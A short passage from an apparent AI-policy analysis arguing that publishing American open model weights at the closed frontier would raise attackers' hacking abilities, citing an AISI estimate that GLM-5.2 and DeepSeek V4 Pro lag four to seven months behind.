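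An American release could help attackers much more if its abilities were close to those of the best closed models. AISI estimated in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. If an American developer published weights at that frontier, attackers would gain abilities that no Chinese open model could yet give them. Preventing such a release would deny them those abilities until Chinese developers caught up and published their own models.
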